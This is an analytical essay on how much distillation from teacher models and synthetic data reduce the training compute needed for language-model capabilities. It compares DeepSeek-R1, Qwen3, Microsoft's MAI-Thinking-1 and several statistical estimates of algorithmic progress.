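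The researchers estimate that the mixture has a lower floor than web text, so the speed-up depends on the target loss. It would be the same at every loss if both datasets had the same floor and exponent. As the target approaches the floor for web text, the amount of web text required grows without limit, and the speed-up grows with it. A single figure such as 5× or 10× applies only to a particular target. It is also less reliable near the floor, where a small error in *E* changes it greatly.

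The 5–10× speed-up doesn't include the compute used to write the synthetic text. Training a 1-billion-parameter student takes 6 billion operations per token. If a 7-billion-parameter model writes a third of the tokens, that adds about 4.7 billion operations per training token on average, not counting the compute used to read the source pages. This would reduce the speed-up to roughly 3–6× for a developer who uses the text to train only one model.

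The choice of baseline matters more. Web text without a quality filter is a poor baseline by current standards, and rewriting a messy page fixes some of the problems that a filter would remove. In the experiments on datasets from 2019 to 2025, better selection and cleaning gave a 12× gain. A developer who would otherwise train on well-filtered text would probably gain less from rewriting than Kang and colleagues measured.

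When they held the data at 50 billion tokens and increased the student model's size, the textbook mixture's advantage over web text also appeared to shrink, and models trained only on rewritten pages fell behind those trained on web text. The researchers measured only loss and didn't test reasoning or other tasks, though many developers use synthetic text mainly to improve performance on such tasks.

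### Reasoning: copying traces or practising alone

The best-known comparison for reasoning comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced the R1 model. DeepSeek's researchers trained two copies of the same base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. They trained the first with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems. They fine-tuned the second, without reinforcement learning, on 800,000 examples generated with R1.

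| Benchmark | Reinforcement learning | R1's examples | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 48% |
| MATH-500 (easier competition problems) | 91.6% | 94.3% | 32% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 16% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 28% |

The last column shows the share of the first model's errors that disappear with the second method. On MATH-500, that share is about a third, even though the scores differ by less than three points.

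The reinforcement learning run was a reasonable baseline, since it did about as well as QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model of the same size from Alibaba. But the researchers didn't match the compute of the two methods, and reinforcement learning almost certainly took much more. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens, which Epoch AI considers enough to distil R1, takes about 8 × 10²⁰ operations. That is roughly 500 hours on one of Nvidia's H800 chips, at 40% of its 16-bit speed. DeepSeek used 101,000 H800-hours for reinforcement learning on R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 that uses 37 billion parameters on each token. If the 32-billion-parameter model's run took a similar amount, reinforcement learning used over a hundred times as much compute as distillation and produced lower scores.

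Even so, the results don't give a teacher multiplier. The paper reports only the final scores from reinforcement learning, not how they rose with compute, so we can't tell whether the untaught model would have reached 72.6% on AIME after twice as many steps, a hundred times as many, or never. If its score levelled off below 72.6%, there would be no finite multiplier for that score.

R1-Zero, trained with reinforcement learning alone, scored 77.9% on the same test, so reinforcement learning can produce the skill without traces to copy. But its base model was much larger, with 671 billion parameters in total. Distillation let the small model use what the large one had learned. Reinforcement learning and data preparation for R1 took 147,000 H800 GPU-hours, on top of the base model's pretraining.

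Alibaba compared the two approaches for its small models. According to Hugging Face's account of the Qwen3 report, on-policy distillation from a large teacher took about a tenth of the GPU-hours of reinforcement learning and gave better results. Because the results were also better, that would be an efficiency multiplier of more than 10× for this stage of training, provided that the teacher already exists.

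Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO*, counted operations and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared on-policy distillation (OPD) with GRPO, a common form of RLVR in which a model makes several attempts at each problem and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. The costs per token of the student's attempts are:

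$$\text{GRPO} = 10N_S \qquad\qquad \text{OPD} = 10N_S + 2N_T$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters, with the subscript *S* for the student and *T* for the teacher. The 10 consists of 2 for writing the token, 2 for recomputing its probability and 6 for updating the student. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher, each token takes nearly five times as much compute under distillation. To be worthwhile, the teacher's feedback has to reduce the number of tokens needed by at least that factor.

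When both methods used eight attempts per problem, reinforcement learning usually outperformed distillation from outside teachers, which were the finished Qwen3 models that Alibaba had released. On programming problems, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 46.4% by reinforcement learning with 0.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. When the same model learned from an 8-billion-parameter teacher, it peaked at 36.7% after 45.7 × 10¹⁸ operations.

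Liu and colleagues also selected mathematics problems that should have favoured distillation. Their smallest student had failed all 32 attempts at each problem, while the teacher succeeded more than 60% of the time. A checker that rewards only correct answers gives such a student very little to learn from. Reinforcement learning still outperformed distillation on new problems of the same kind. Distillation reached higher peaks in three of the eight difficulty groups on a separate set of competition problems, but these were groups where the teacher did worst.

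A teacher made by training the student itself with reinforcement learning was far more effective. The researchers used it to teach a fresh copy of the original student. The table shows the mathematics results for a 4-billion-parameter student. The multipliers are relative to the 10.1 × 10¹⁸ operations that reinforcement learning needed to score 33.9%.

| Training method | Score | Operations | Multiplier for an existing teacher | Multiplier counting the teacher's reinforcement learning |
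|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 33.9% | 10.1 × 10¹⁸ | | |
| Outside teacher with 8 billion parameters | 34.2% at its peak | 27.2 × 10¹⁸ | 0.4× | Lower still |
| Student's own trained version, eight attempts per problem | 33.9% | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 6× | 0.9× |
| Student's own trained version, one attempt per problem | 33.9% | 0.2 × 10¹⁸ | 50× | Just under 1× |

The 50× saving applies if the teacher already exists, but it can't make the capability cheaper to create. The developer has already paid for reinforcement learning to get a model with that score, so training a second one adds to the total cost.

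The method becomes useful when a developer wants to combine skills. Liu and colleagues trained one specialist in mathematics and another in code, then used both to teach a single student. Training the specialists took 10.7 × 10¹⁸ operations, and the final distillation took only 0.55 × 10¹⁸. The whole process after pretraining matched reinforcement learning on both subjects at once with 42% less compute, a multiplier of 1.7×. With four subjects, the saving was 32%, or about 1.5×. All the teachers came from the developer's own base model, so losing access to rivals' models would not remove this gain.

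Outside teachers seem to fail partly because they write differently from the student. Students did better when their 16 most likely next tokens overlapped more with the teacher's at the start of training. Students of outside teachers also wrote longer and longer answers until they reached the length limit, so each training step took more compute.

The result depends on how the developer sets up distillation. When the student made one attempt per problem instead of eight, distillation from an outside teacher outperformed reinforcement learning in mathematics, but not in code or on mixed subjects. That setting updates the student eight times as often for the same total number of attempts. Liu and colleagues tested only the standard version of on-policy distillation, and newer versions may do better. They also found that some published comparisons favouring distillation gave the two methods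 different numbers of attempts.

These results are compatible with DeepSeek's. Its student copied finished traces, which takes less compute than having a teacher grade every token. Liu and colleagues used copied traces only to prepare some of their students before the comparison began, and didn't test them as a substitute for reinforcement learning. Alibaba's result is harder to reconcile with theirs. Alibaba measured hours instead of operations, and hours also depend on how fully each method uses the chips. But that difference alone is unlikely to explain why Alibaba found a tenfold saving where Liu and colleagues found a disadvantage.

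### How untaught is the untaught model?

In most of these comparisons, the model trained without a teacher had already learned from one indirectly. Lu and Liu trained every model on FineWeb-Edu, whose creators used Llama's scores to help choose the pages. Their multiplier of 1.4× therefore measures only what direct teaching adds to this indirect teaching.

For reasoning, the problem is the base model. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on large amounts of synthetic mathematics and code, as Millidge pointed out, and Liu and colleagues started both of their methods from Qwen3 base models. In some runs, the student had also been trained on a teacher's outputs before reinforcement learning began, because they first fine-tuned it on OpenThoughts, a public collection of reasoning traces from the finished version of Alibaba's QwQ-32B.

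DeepSeek's researchers tried to rule out this kind of help. They repeated their reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. So a small model can learn to reason better without traces from a reasoning model. But Qwen2-Math-7B's training data could still have included ordinary answers written by earlier models such as GPT-4. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on R1's traces also scored much higher, at 55.5%, though it started from a newer base model.

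Hidden teachers can bias the multiplier in either direction. They help the untaught model, which makes the additional teacher look less valuable than it would be without any model outputs. But they may also prepare a student to learn from the additional teacher. A base model that has seen many worked solutions may need only a few thousand traces to start reasoning at length, while one that has seen none might need far more. A fair test would start from a base model trained only on human text, and none of these reasoning experiments did.

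The evidence on model size is also incomplete. The table converts Lu and Liu's results for three student sizes into multipliers, using an 8-billion-parameter teacher and 50 billion training tokens for every model. As before, the multipliers exclude the teacher's costs.

| Student's parameters | Improvement in perplexity | Teacher multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 2.8% | 1.2× |
| 1.7 billion | 3.9% | 1.4× |
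| 3.8 billion | 2.8% | 1.2× |

It isn't clear whether bigger students benefit more from a teacher. In *Gemma 2*, a taught model with 200 million parameters matches an untaught one 1.4 times its size, and a taught model with 400 million matches one 2.5 times its size, but rounding could explain much of that difference. All of these students are also small compared with cheap commercial models, and a multiplier from a 50-billion-token run may not hold for one with trillions of tokens.

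None of the experiments measures how the multiplier changes from year to year, which determines the teachers' contribution to the falling cost. Comparing the 2024 and 2026 pretraining results wouldn't show it, because the two groups used different data, teachers and tests. To measure that change, researchers would have to train the same student with the best teachers available in successive years and plot each result against the same curve for training without a teacher.

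## How do models built without outside teachers compare with the rest?

None of the reasoning experiments began with a base model free of hidden teachers. Finished models offer other evidence, because a few developers say they trained theirs without any other company's outputs. If such a model performs as well as its rivals for a similar amount of compute, outside teachers can't be saving much compute. The best-documented case is MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model Microsoft released in June 2026.

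### What Microsoft says it left out

Microsoft used to rely on other developers' models. According to *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Microsoft distilled its Phi models from OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 and fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1 to make MAI-DS-R1.

Microsoft AI's technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), makes three claims about the new model. The developers put no text generated by language models into pretraining, and tried to remove any that their web crawl had picked up. They didn't distil from third-party models. They began reinforcement learning from a checkpoint with "no prior exposure to reasoning traces". The third claim is much harder for the developers to know than the first two, because it depends on what was in trillions of tokens of text rather than on what they did.

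MAI-Thinking-1 has about 1 trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them on each token. Its developers pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (35 \times 10^{9}) \times (30 \times 10^{12}) \approx 6.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

A middle stage of training on 3.55 trillion tokens, selected from the same text, brings the total to about 7.0 × 10²⁴.

The hardware figures give a second, rough estimate of the pretraining compute. Microsoft used 8,192 Nvidia GB200 chips at about 20% of their rated 16-bit speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Overhead took up 51 hours, or 10% of the pretraining run, leaving about 459 hours of useful work. That comes to 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations, within 10% of the first estimate. The reported model size and token count are therefore plausible, but this doesn't show where the tokens came from.

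After pretraining, the developers used reinforcement learning to train three specialist models, one in science and mathematics, one in coding and tool use, and one in helpfulness and safety. They fine-tuned a single model on the specialists' answers and finished with a short round of reinforcement learning. When a training run collapsed or a better base model became available, they distilled the model into itself by fine-tuning a base model on about a million reasoning traces from the earlier run, then continued training from there.

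Microsoft used teachers heavily, all of them its own models. Its case resembles the hypothetical one where developers lose access to each other's outputs but keep everything else.

### Where other models helped anyway

Microsoft did have outside teachers if a teacher is any model whose outputs a developer uses in training. Microsoft AI used Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to score the quality of web pages about code, with a prompt tuned on about 2,000 human labels. The pages that passed supplied 233 billion tokens. A much smaller Qwen model turned every web page into a list of numbers representing its content. Microsoft's own classifiers judged quality from those numbers, and the developers discarded the bottom 70% of general English pages.

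As with Llama's scores for FineWeb-Edu, the Qwen models only chose text, and human labels could have replaced them.

Models prepared more of the material for reinforcement learning. They rewrote multiple-choice questions and proofs as problems with checkable answers. Four tiers of models then attempted each problem to gauge its difficulty. If the strongest tier's answer differed from the textbook's, a judge model compared the two, and the developers dropped the problem if the judge chose the model's answer. Models also wrote more than 150 simulated business environments containing 130,000 tasks.

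For software engineering, an AI agent tried to turn 4.87 million proposed code changes from GitHub, each linked to a reported problem, into exercises that a program could grade. After several rounds of checks, 265,617 remained.

Microsoft AI describes these helpers only as language models, agents or judges, so outsiders can't tell whether they were Microsoft's own. That matters most for the judges, which graded MAI-Thinking-1's answers during reinforcement learning. Anthropic calls it distillation when DeepSeek asks Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria. If OpenAI's models were the judges, Microsoft did something similar, though with a partner's permission.

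Some text from outside models may also have entered through the prompts. The developers trained the model's style partly on logs from Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, which has long run on OpenAI's models. Training rewarded the model's own replies, but a logged conversation with several turns could include earlier replies from OpenAI's models.

### Comparison with models of similar size

The table compares MAI-Thinking-1 with three Chinese open-weight models that use a similar number of parameters on each token. Microsoft AI took the other models' scores from their developers' announcements. The token counts also come from the developers, and the compute is calculated from the usual formula.

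| | MAI-Thinking-1 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Kimi K2.6 | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 35 billion | 37 billion | 32 billion | 40 billion |
| Training tokens | 33.6 trillion | At least 14.8 trillion | About 30.5 trillion | 28.5 trillion |
| Training compute (operations) | 7.0 × 10²⁴ | At least 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97.0% | 93.1% | | |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 94.5% | | 96.4% | 95.3% |
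| HMMT February 2026 (mathematics) | 84.9% | | 92.7% | 82.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 84.2% | 82.4% | 90.5% | 86.2% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 87.7% | 83.3% | 89.6% | |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 73.5% | 73.1% | 80.2% | |
| SWE-Bench Pro (harder software tasks) | 52.8% | | 58.6% | 58.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 46.0% | 46.4% | 66.7% | 69.0% |

DeepSeek's figure is a minimum because it covers only the original pretraining of V3, the model V3.2 is based on. Kimi's figure combines 15.5 trillion tokens for the original K2 with about 15 trillion tokens of text and images for a later version.

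MAI-Thinking-1 performs about as well as DeepSeek V3.2, or slightly better, but used roughly twice as much training compute. If outside teachers explained the whole difference, they would have roughly halved the compute needed. But DeepSeek pretrained V3 in 2024, so Microsoft had well over a year of additional published research to draw on. Without that research, Microsoft might have needed more than twice DeepSeek's compute.

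The other two models used almost as much compute as MAI-Thinking-1. Kimi K2.6 scored higher on all seven benchmarks they share, and GLM-5.1 on four of five. The gaps are one or two points on AIME but more than 20 on Terminal-Bench. Taken at face value, these gaps would mean that outside teachers add little in competition mathematics and a lot in tasks that require many steps on a computer. They can't be converted into a multiplier, because Microsoft hasn't published how MAI-Thinking-1's final scores rise with training compute.

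It also isn't clear how much the three rivals learned from outside teachers. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes Kimi, of collecting Claude's answers in bulk. For Z.AI, which makes GLM, the main evidence is the unnamed source's explanation for its delayed model. None of this shows how much outside text went into the models in the table. If it was very little, the table compares models that all had about the same amount of help.

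### Comparison before post-training

Microsoft AI also compared base models, which removes differences in reinforcement learning. It measured how well each model predicted text that Microsoft had kept out of its own training data, in bits per byte, where lower is better. Two of Microsoft's own models, both trained on 30 trillion tokens, make it possible to estimate a multiplier. One has 23 billion active parameters, and the other, MAI-Thinking-1's base model, has 35 billion.

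The base model of the original Kimi K2 scores between Microsoft's two models on all four tests. Moonshot used a language model to rephrase some of K2's pretraining text, a practice Microsoft says it avoided. K2's pretraining took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations. Interpolating between Microsoft's two models, with compute on a log scale, gives an estimate of the compute Microsoft would have needed to match K2.

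| Held-out text | Microsoft, 23 billion | Kimi K2 | Microsoft, 35 billion | Compute Microsoft needs to match K2 | Ratio to K2's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.2483 | 0.2478 | 0.2441 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.5× |
| Questions and answers | 0.4511 | 0.4459 | 0.4421 | 5.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.8× |
| Science and engineering | 0.4133 | 0.4038 | 0.3978 | 5.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.8× |
| Mathematics | 0.3937 | 0.3853 | 0.3844 | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.0× |

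Rephrased text probably explains only part of this 1.5–2× advantage. Microsoft trained its larger model on about 860 tokens per active parameter, compared with about 480 for K2, and heavier overtraining uses compute less efficiently. The smaller Microsoft model also used an older recipe, so a model trained with its successor's recipe might match K2 with less compute than the interpolation suggests.

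Other choices could have made K2's advantage look smaller than it is. Microsoft chose the tests, used its own training software as the code test, and selected its mixture of training data to do well on a larger set of similar tests. Even so, this is probably the best comparison available at this scale. The result is close to the 1.4–1.7× that Lu and Liu measured in much smaller experiments on learning from a teacher's probabilities, although rephrasing is a different method.

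### Reasoning without anyone else's traces

DeepSeek taught a model, R1-Zero, to reason without copying another model's reasoning before Microsoft did. R1-Zero started as the base model of DeepSeek-V3, and reinforcement learning raised its score on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages, which is one reason DeepSeek used a small set of example traces when it trained R1.

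In 2025 Mistral reported a similar result for Magistral Medium. It applied reinforcement learning to its existing Mistral Medium 3 without using traces from any reasoning model, and the AIME 2024 score rose from 26.8% to 73.6%. Mistral then trained a smaller model with 24 billion parameters. That model scored about 65% on the same test with either fine-tuning on Magistral Medium's traces or reinforcement learning alone, and about 71% when Mistral used one after the other.

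This result differs from DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter comparison, in which copying R1's traces worked far better than reinforcement learning. The quality of the teacher may explain some of the difference, since R1 scored higher than Magistral Medium. Mistral may also have had a better reinforcement learning recipe because it had read DeepSeek's paper. Either way, a small model's need for a teacher seems to depend on how well its developer can run reinforcement learning.

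None of these models shows what a base model trained only on human text could do. Mistral hasn't disclosed Mistral Medium 3's training data. DeepSeek says it didn't deliberately add synthetic data from OpenAI to V3's pretraining, but acknowledges that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

The problem is easier to see in the Olmo 3 family, because its training data are public. In 2025 its developer, the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, released versions called RL-Zero, which it trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model with 7 billion parameters. "Zero" means that there was no fine-tuning between the base model and reinforcement learning. It doesn't mean that the model had no teacher, because the middle stage of the base model's training included reasoning traces from other developers' models.

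Microsoft went further with MAI-Thinking-1 and tried to keep model-written text out of the earlier stages too. Beren Millidge, who wrote the essay on data progress, considers example traces useful but unnecessary for this kind of training. A developer without traces can have the base model attempt each problem many times, keep the successes and fine-tune on them. Millidge says this works but wastes some compute. Avoiding that waste is part of the saving from using a teacher, but neither Microsoft nor Mistral has published a matched run that would measure it.

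### Other reasons the models differ

Microsoft had resources that many developers of cheap models lack. Its pretraining run used 8,192 of Nvidia's best chips for about three weeks, or more than 4 million chip-hours. It also bought books and journals, commissioned problems from experts and hired people to rate answers. These purchases can replace a teacher, but they don't appear in a count of training operations. The teacher multiplier could therefore be larger when measured in dollars than in compute.

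Microsoft AI also built MAI-Thinking-1 with methods that others had tested. It took its basic reinforcement learning algorithm from DeepSeek, along with the prompt that first got the model to reason before answering. The model's tokenizer comes from OpenAI, and one part of its design follows Google's Gemma 3. A developer with neither outside models nor published research would have had to find these methods itself, so we can't tell from MAI-Thinking-1 how fast progress would be without frontier companies.

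Training for a particular benchmark can create or remove a large gap between models' scores. On MRCR, which tests whether a model can find and copy passages from a very long text, MAI-Thinking-1 scored 60%, while the best models score about 95%. Microsoft AI found that training on 1,000 synthetic examples of the task raised a much smaller model from the same family above 90%. It left those examples out of MAI-Thinking-1's training because it had no evidence that they improved the model more generally. The 35-point gap is therefore poor evidence that the lack of outside teachers made the model weaker.

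The same could apply to Terminal-Bench. Microsoft didn't train the model on that kind of task, and gave it only two tools for software work, one for running commands and one for editing text. Mathematics, where the model does best, made up 58.5% of the problems in its science and mathematics set.

The published cases also probably make building a model without outside teachers look easier than it is, because a company that tries and fails has little reason to announce it.

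Outsiders also have to trust Microsoft's account. DeepLearning.AI's *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own* noted that nobody had yet published an independent evaluation of the model. Microsoft hasn't listed its datasets or data providers, and the entry for a public data summary in Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* contains only a note that the provider hasn't supplied one.

Microsoft AI also has a commercial reason to stress where its data came from, because it markets the model to businesses that care about this. The launch announcement, as quoted by Willison (2026), described the training data as "commercially licensed". Six days later, an updated version, Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), called the data "traceable" but kept the same statement about distillation. According to the technical report, only some of the data were licensed and the rest were publicly available.

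### Can a recent web crawl be free of chatbot text?

People have been posting chatbots' answers online since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and more recently they have also posted long reasoning traces. Millidge is "moderately sceptical" that Microsoft removed all such traces from its data, because they are now all over the internet.

Microsoft AI scored web pages with its own detector of AI-written text, then inspected websites by hand and removed those with large amounts of it. It used no open training datasets and blocked Hugging Face's website, where developers share many collections of reasoning traces. These steps probably removed the most concentrated sources of AI-written text.

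Code is harder to clean of AI-generated material. It made up 55% of the pretraining tokens, and Microsoft collected it from GitHub up to June 2025, when many programmers were already using AI assistants. Microsoft's examples of its filters for generated code cover files that software tools produce automatically, which are easier to recognise by name than a function that a programmer copied from a chatbot. Microsoft AI says that GitHub holds many copies of nearly every benchmark, typically with solutions and text generated by models, and that its methods for removing leaked test questions are imperfect.

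A very small leak could contain a lot of teaching material. The 4 billion tokens that Epoch AI considers enough to distil R1 would be one in every 7,500 of Microsoft's 30 trillion tokens, far too small a share for spot checks to rule out. Scattered traces would probably teach a model less than the same traces would in a dedicated round of fine-tuning. But for the middle stage of training, Microsoft selected documents that showed structured reasoning, mostly from PDFs, so any reasoning traces in the source material would have had a good chance of being included. Research papers now print traces as examples, and Microsoft's own report contains several pages of them.

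The model's behaviour doesn't show whether it learned from an outside teacher. In one excerpt, a weak, early version adds three numbers incorrectly, writes "Wait", and corrects itself. Reasoning models typically do this, but people on forums do too, and reinforcement learning could already have encouraged the habit by then.

If traces did leak in, MAI-Thinking-1 had more help from frontier models than its developers intended, and the comparisons understate the value of outside teachers. A developer could largely avoid this by using only pages captured before ChatGPT's release, but would lose several years of newer code and knowledge. Microsoft instead kept the most recent version of each page in Common Crawl.

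## Does measured progress slow when distilled models are left out of the data?

MAI-Thinking-1 is a single model, and it differs from its rivals in many ways besides its teachers. Statistical studies compare the training compute and benchmark scores of many models to try to average out such differences. If teachers drive much of the decline in cost, the decline should look slower once an analyst removes the models that had teachers.

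Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind left distilled models out of their data and found almost no change in measured progress. The training compute needed for a fixed capability fell by about 6× a year without distilled models and about 5× a year with them. But both figures are very uncertain, and nobody has a reliable list of which models are distilled.

### Two ways to measure progress

Epoch AI describes two common methods. In the simpler one, the analyst picks a level of capability and finds the first model that reached it, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. A line through those models gives the yearly rate of decline in the training compute needed.

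This method needs few assumptions, but each line is usually based on a handful of models, so one unusual model can distort it. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line drawn through only those two models would imply that the compute needed for that performance falls by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

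The other method fits an equation for capability, compute and date to many models at once. It uses more of the data but gives a wrong answer if the equation is wrong, as Whitfill argued about the fit behind the 22,000-fold estimate. The estimates Epoch AI collected from both methods range from about 1.1× to 300× a year, including their error bars.

### The estimate with and without distilled models

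Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, began by putting models that had taken different tests on a common scale. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(C - D)\big)$$

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how quickly scores rise as capability increases. σ is an S-shaped curve between 0% and 100%, and a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

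The researchers then related capability to training compute, *F*:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

The slope *k* measures how much capability rises with compute, and *b* measures the quality of a model's algorithms and data. They estimated *k* within families of models that share a training recipe but differ in size. With *k* fixed, they calculated *b* for every other model and measured how fast it rose among those that set new records for capability. Without distilled models, *k* averaged 0.168 and *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

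$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 5.9$$

Distilled models were left out because the aim was to relate capability to the compute used in a model's final training run. For a distilled model, that figure doesn't include the compute used to train its teacher.

The researchers also ran the analysis with distilled models included, which let them add a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and lowered the estimate to about 5×. But the direction of this change is doubtful. The rounded inputs they give for the larger sample, 0.1625 for *k* and 0.3 for the yearly rise in *b*, work out to 6.3×. The 95% confidence interval for the rise in *b* is 0.0 to 0.5, which corresponds to anything from no progress to about 22× a year.

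Adding Qwen2.5 also changed the average *k*, which affects the comparison, so the next table uses one family's *k* at a time. It shows the yearly fall in compute among models that set capability records and among models that set efficiency records (the highest *b* so far).

| Family used for *k* | *k* | Capability records, distilled models out | Capability records, distilled models in | Efficiency records, distilled models out | Efficiency records, distilled models in |
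|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× (2–10) | 5× (3–10) | 8× (6–10) | 9× (5–10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× (1–10) | 3× (2–7) | 4× (3–6) | 4× (1–10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× (7–50) | 20× (8–40) | 30× (20–40) | 30× (20–40) |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.15 | | 8× (4–20) | | 10× (9–20) |

The choice of model families affects the estimate far more than the treatment of distilled models. The main estimate uses three families, all from Meta, with only 12 models in total. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result, but found no strong reason to exclude it. When they estimated *k* from all models with known compute instead of from these three families, the yearly fall among record-setting models was only 2.7×.

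A constant *k* also rules out scale-dependent gains, which is why *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls this type of equation misspecified.

### Why the rates could match even if teachers matter

The main estimate uses models that set capability records, which distilled models seldom do because most are smaller, cheaper versions of a frontier model. Adding them to the data therefore changes the estimate little, however much their teachers contributed. For the efficiency records, which are closer to the trailing edge, the largest change in the table is from 8× to 9×.

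A steady benefit would not show up in a yearly rate either. If the teacher multiplier stayed at 5×, students' *b* would exceed other models' by 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27, every year. That gap equals about a year of progress, but removing the students would not change the trend.

A more basic problem is that companies often don't disclose whether they distilled a model. Ho and colleagues think OpenAI may have partly distilled even o3, a frontier model when it came out, from GPT-4.5. They also believe many recent models were trained on synthetic data, but they didn't know how much each one used or where to set a cutoff. Their "non-distilled" group therefore probably includes many models that learned from other models.

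Mislabelled students shrink any measured difference between the groups. Let *M* be the true teacher multiplier, and let *p* be the share of actual students in each group. If the groups are otherwise alike, then on average:

$$\text{measured multiplier} = M^{\,p_{\text{labelled}} - p_{\text{unlabelled}}}$$

Suppose *M* is 5, every model labelled as distilled was in fact distilled, and half of the unlabelled models were too. The measured multiplier is then 5^0.5, or about 2.2×. If four-fifths of the unlabelled models were distilled, it falls to about 1.4×.

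Distillation can also affect *k*. If a company uses the largest model in a family to teach the smaller ones, the smaller models score higher than their own compute would predict. Capability then appears to rise less with compute, which lowers *k* and raises the estimated rate of progress. Ho and colleagues' non-distilled estimate avoids this bias only if Meta didn't distil the smaller LLaMA models. They know of no distillation in the LLaMA 3.1 family, whose *k* is the lowest of the three.

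### A faster estimate that keeps distilled models in

Aaron Scher used the simpler method and got a much faster rate. He took Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time averaged ten benchmarks. For every five-point threshold on the index, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The compute required fell by a median of 16× a year across these lines. An average weighted by his own judgement of each line's reliability was 57×, which he rounded to 60×. After considering other evidence, he estimated 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

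These figures are used in policy debates. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on whether governments can keep the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3× to 60× a year, based partly on Scher's work.

Scher considers it unprincipled to drop distilled models. He wants to know how quickly others can match a capability once somebody has reached it, and by default they will use existing models. That is a good reason to include distilled models in a forecast of how capabilities will spread. But it means his rate measures total progress, and he doesn't estimate how much would remain without teacher models. He also acknowledges that companies can restrict access to their models, and mentions a report that Anthropic cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude.

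Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a coauthor of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, raised several objections. He first suggested that two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were responsible for the result. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× but the median stayed at 16×, and Shah withdrew the claim.

A few models or data errors can still change the lines substantially. The 45-point line falls by about 30,000× a year, based on six models released within seven months. It starts with Grok 3, which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched about a week later with far less estimated compute. Each line also follows the lowest compute estimates, so it is more likely to include models whose compute has been underestimated. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200× a year because a few entries in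 the database were wrong.

Shah also pointed out that later models are more likely to have been trained for particular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had looked for this effect by comparing benchmarks that leading developers report with ones they don't. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported ones, equivalent to about twice the training compute, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Students could still benefit more than other models from benchmark-specific training, because a developer can use a teacher to generate practice material that resembles a test.

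Another problem is that reasoning models move some of the cost from training to use, and Scher counted only training compute. He thinks running costs are usually small compared with what a malicious user could afford, while Shah thinks they matter for most economically useful tasks. Despite these objections, Shah agreed that 3× a year was too low for this kind of catching up.

### A small Qwen model and its teachers

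As a check, Scher compared two of Alibaba's open-weight models released about seven and a half months apart. The older one, Qwen2.5-72B, took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, took about 7.8 × 10²³ operations and uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters on each token. It scored higher with an eleventh of the training compute, equivalent to a fall of about 46× a year in the compute needed. Scher concluded that his estimate had passed the check.

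But according to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba post-trained the newer model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, by distillation from larger models. The teachers were Qwen3-32B and the flagship Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 22 billion active parameters. Alibaba trained each teacher on 36 trillion tokens. The table adds one teacher at a time, with the same 10% allowance for post-training that Scher used.

| What the analyst counts | Training compute (operations) | Saving compared with Qwen2.5-72B |
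|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B alone | 0.8 × 10²⁴ | 11× |
| With the flagship as its teacher | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.4× |
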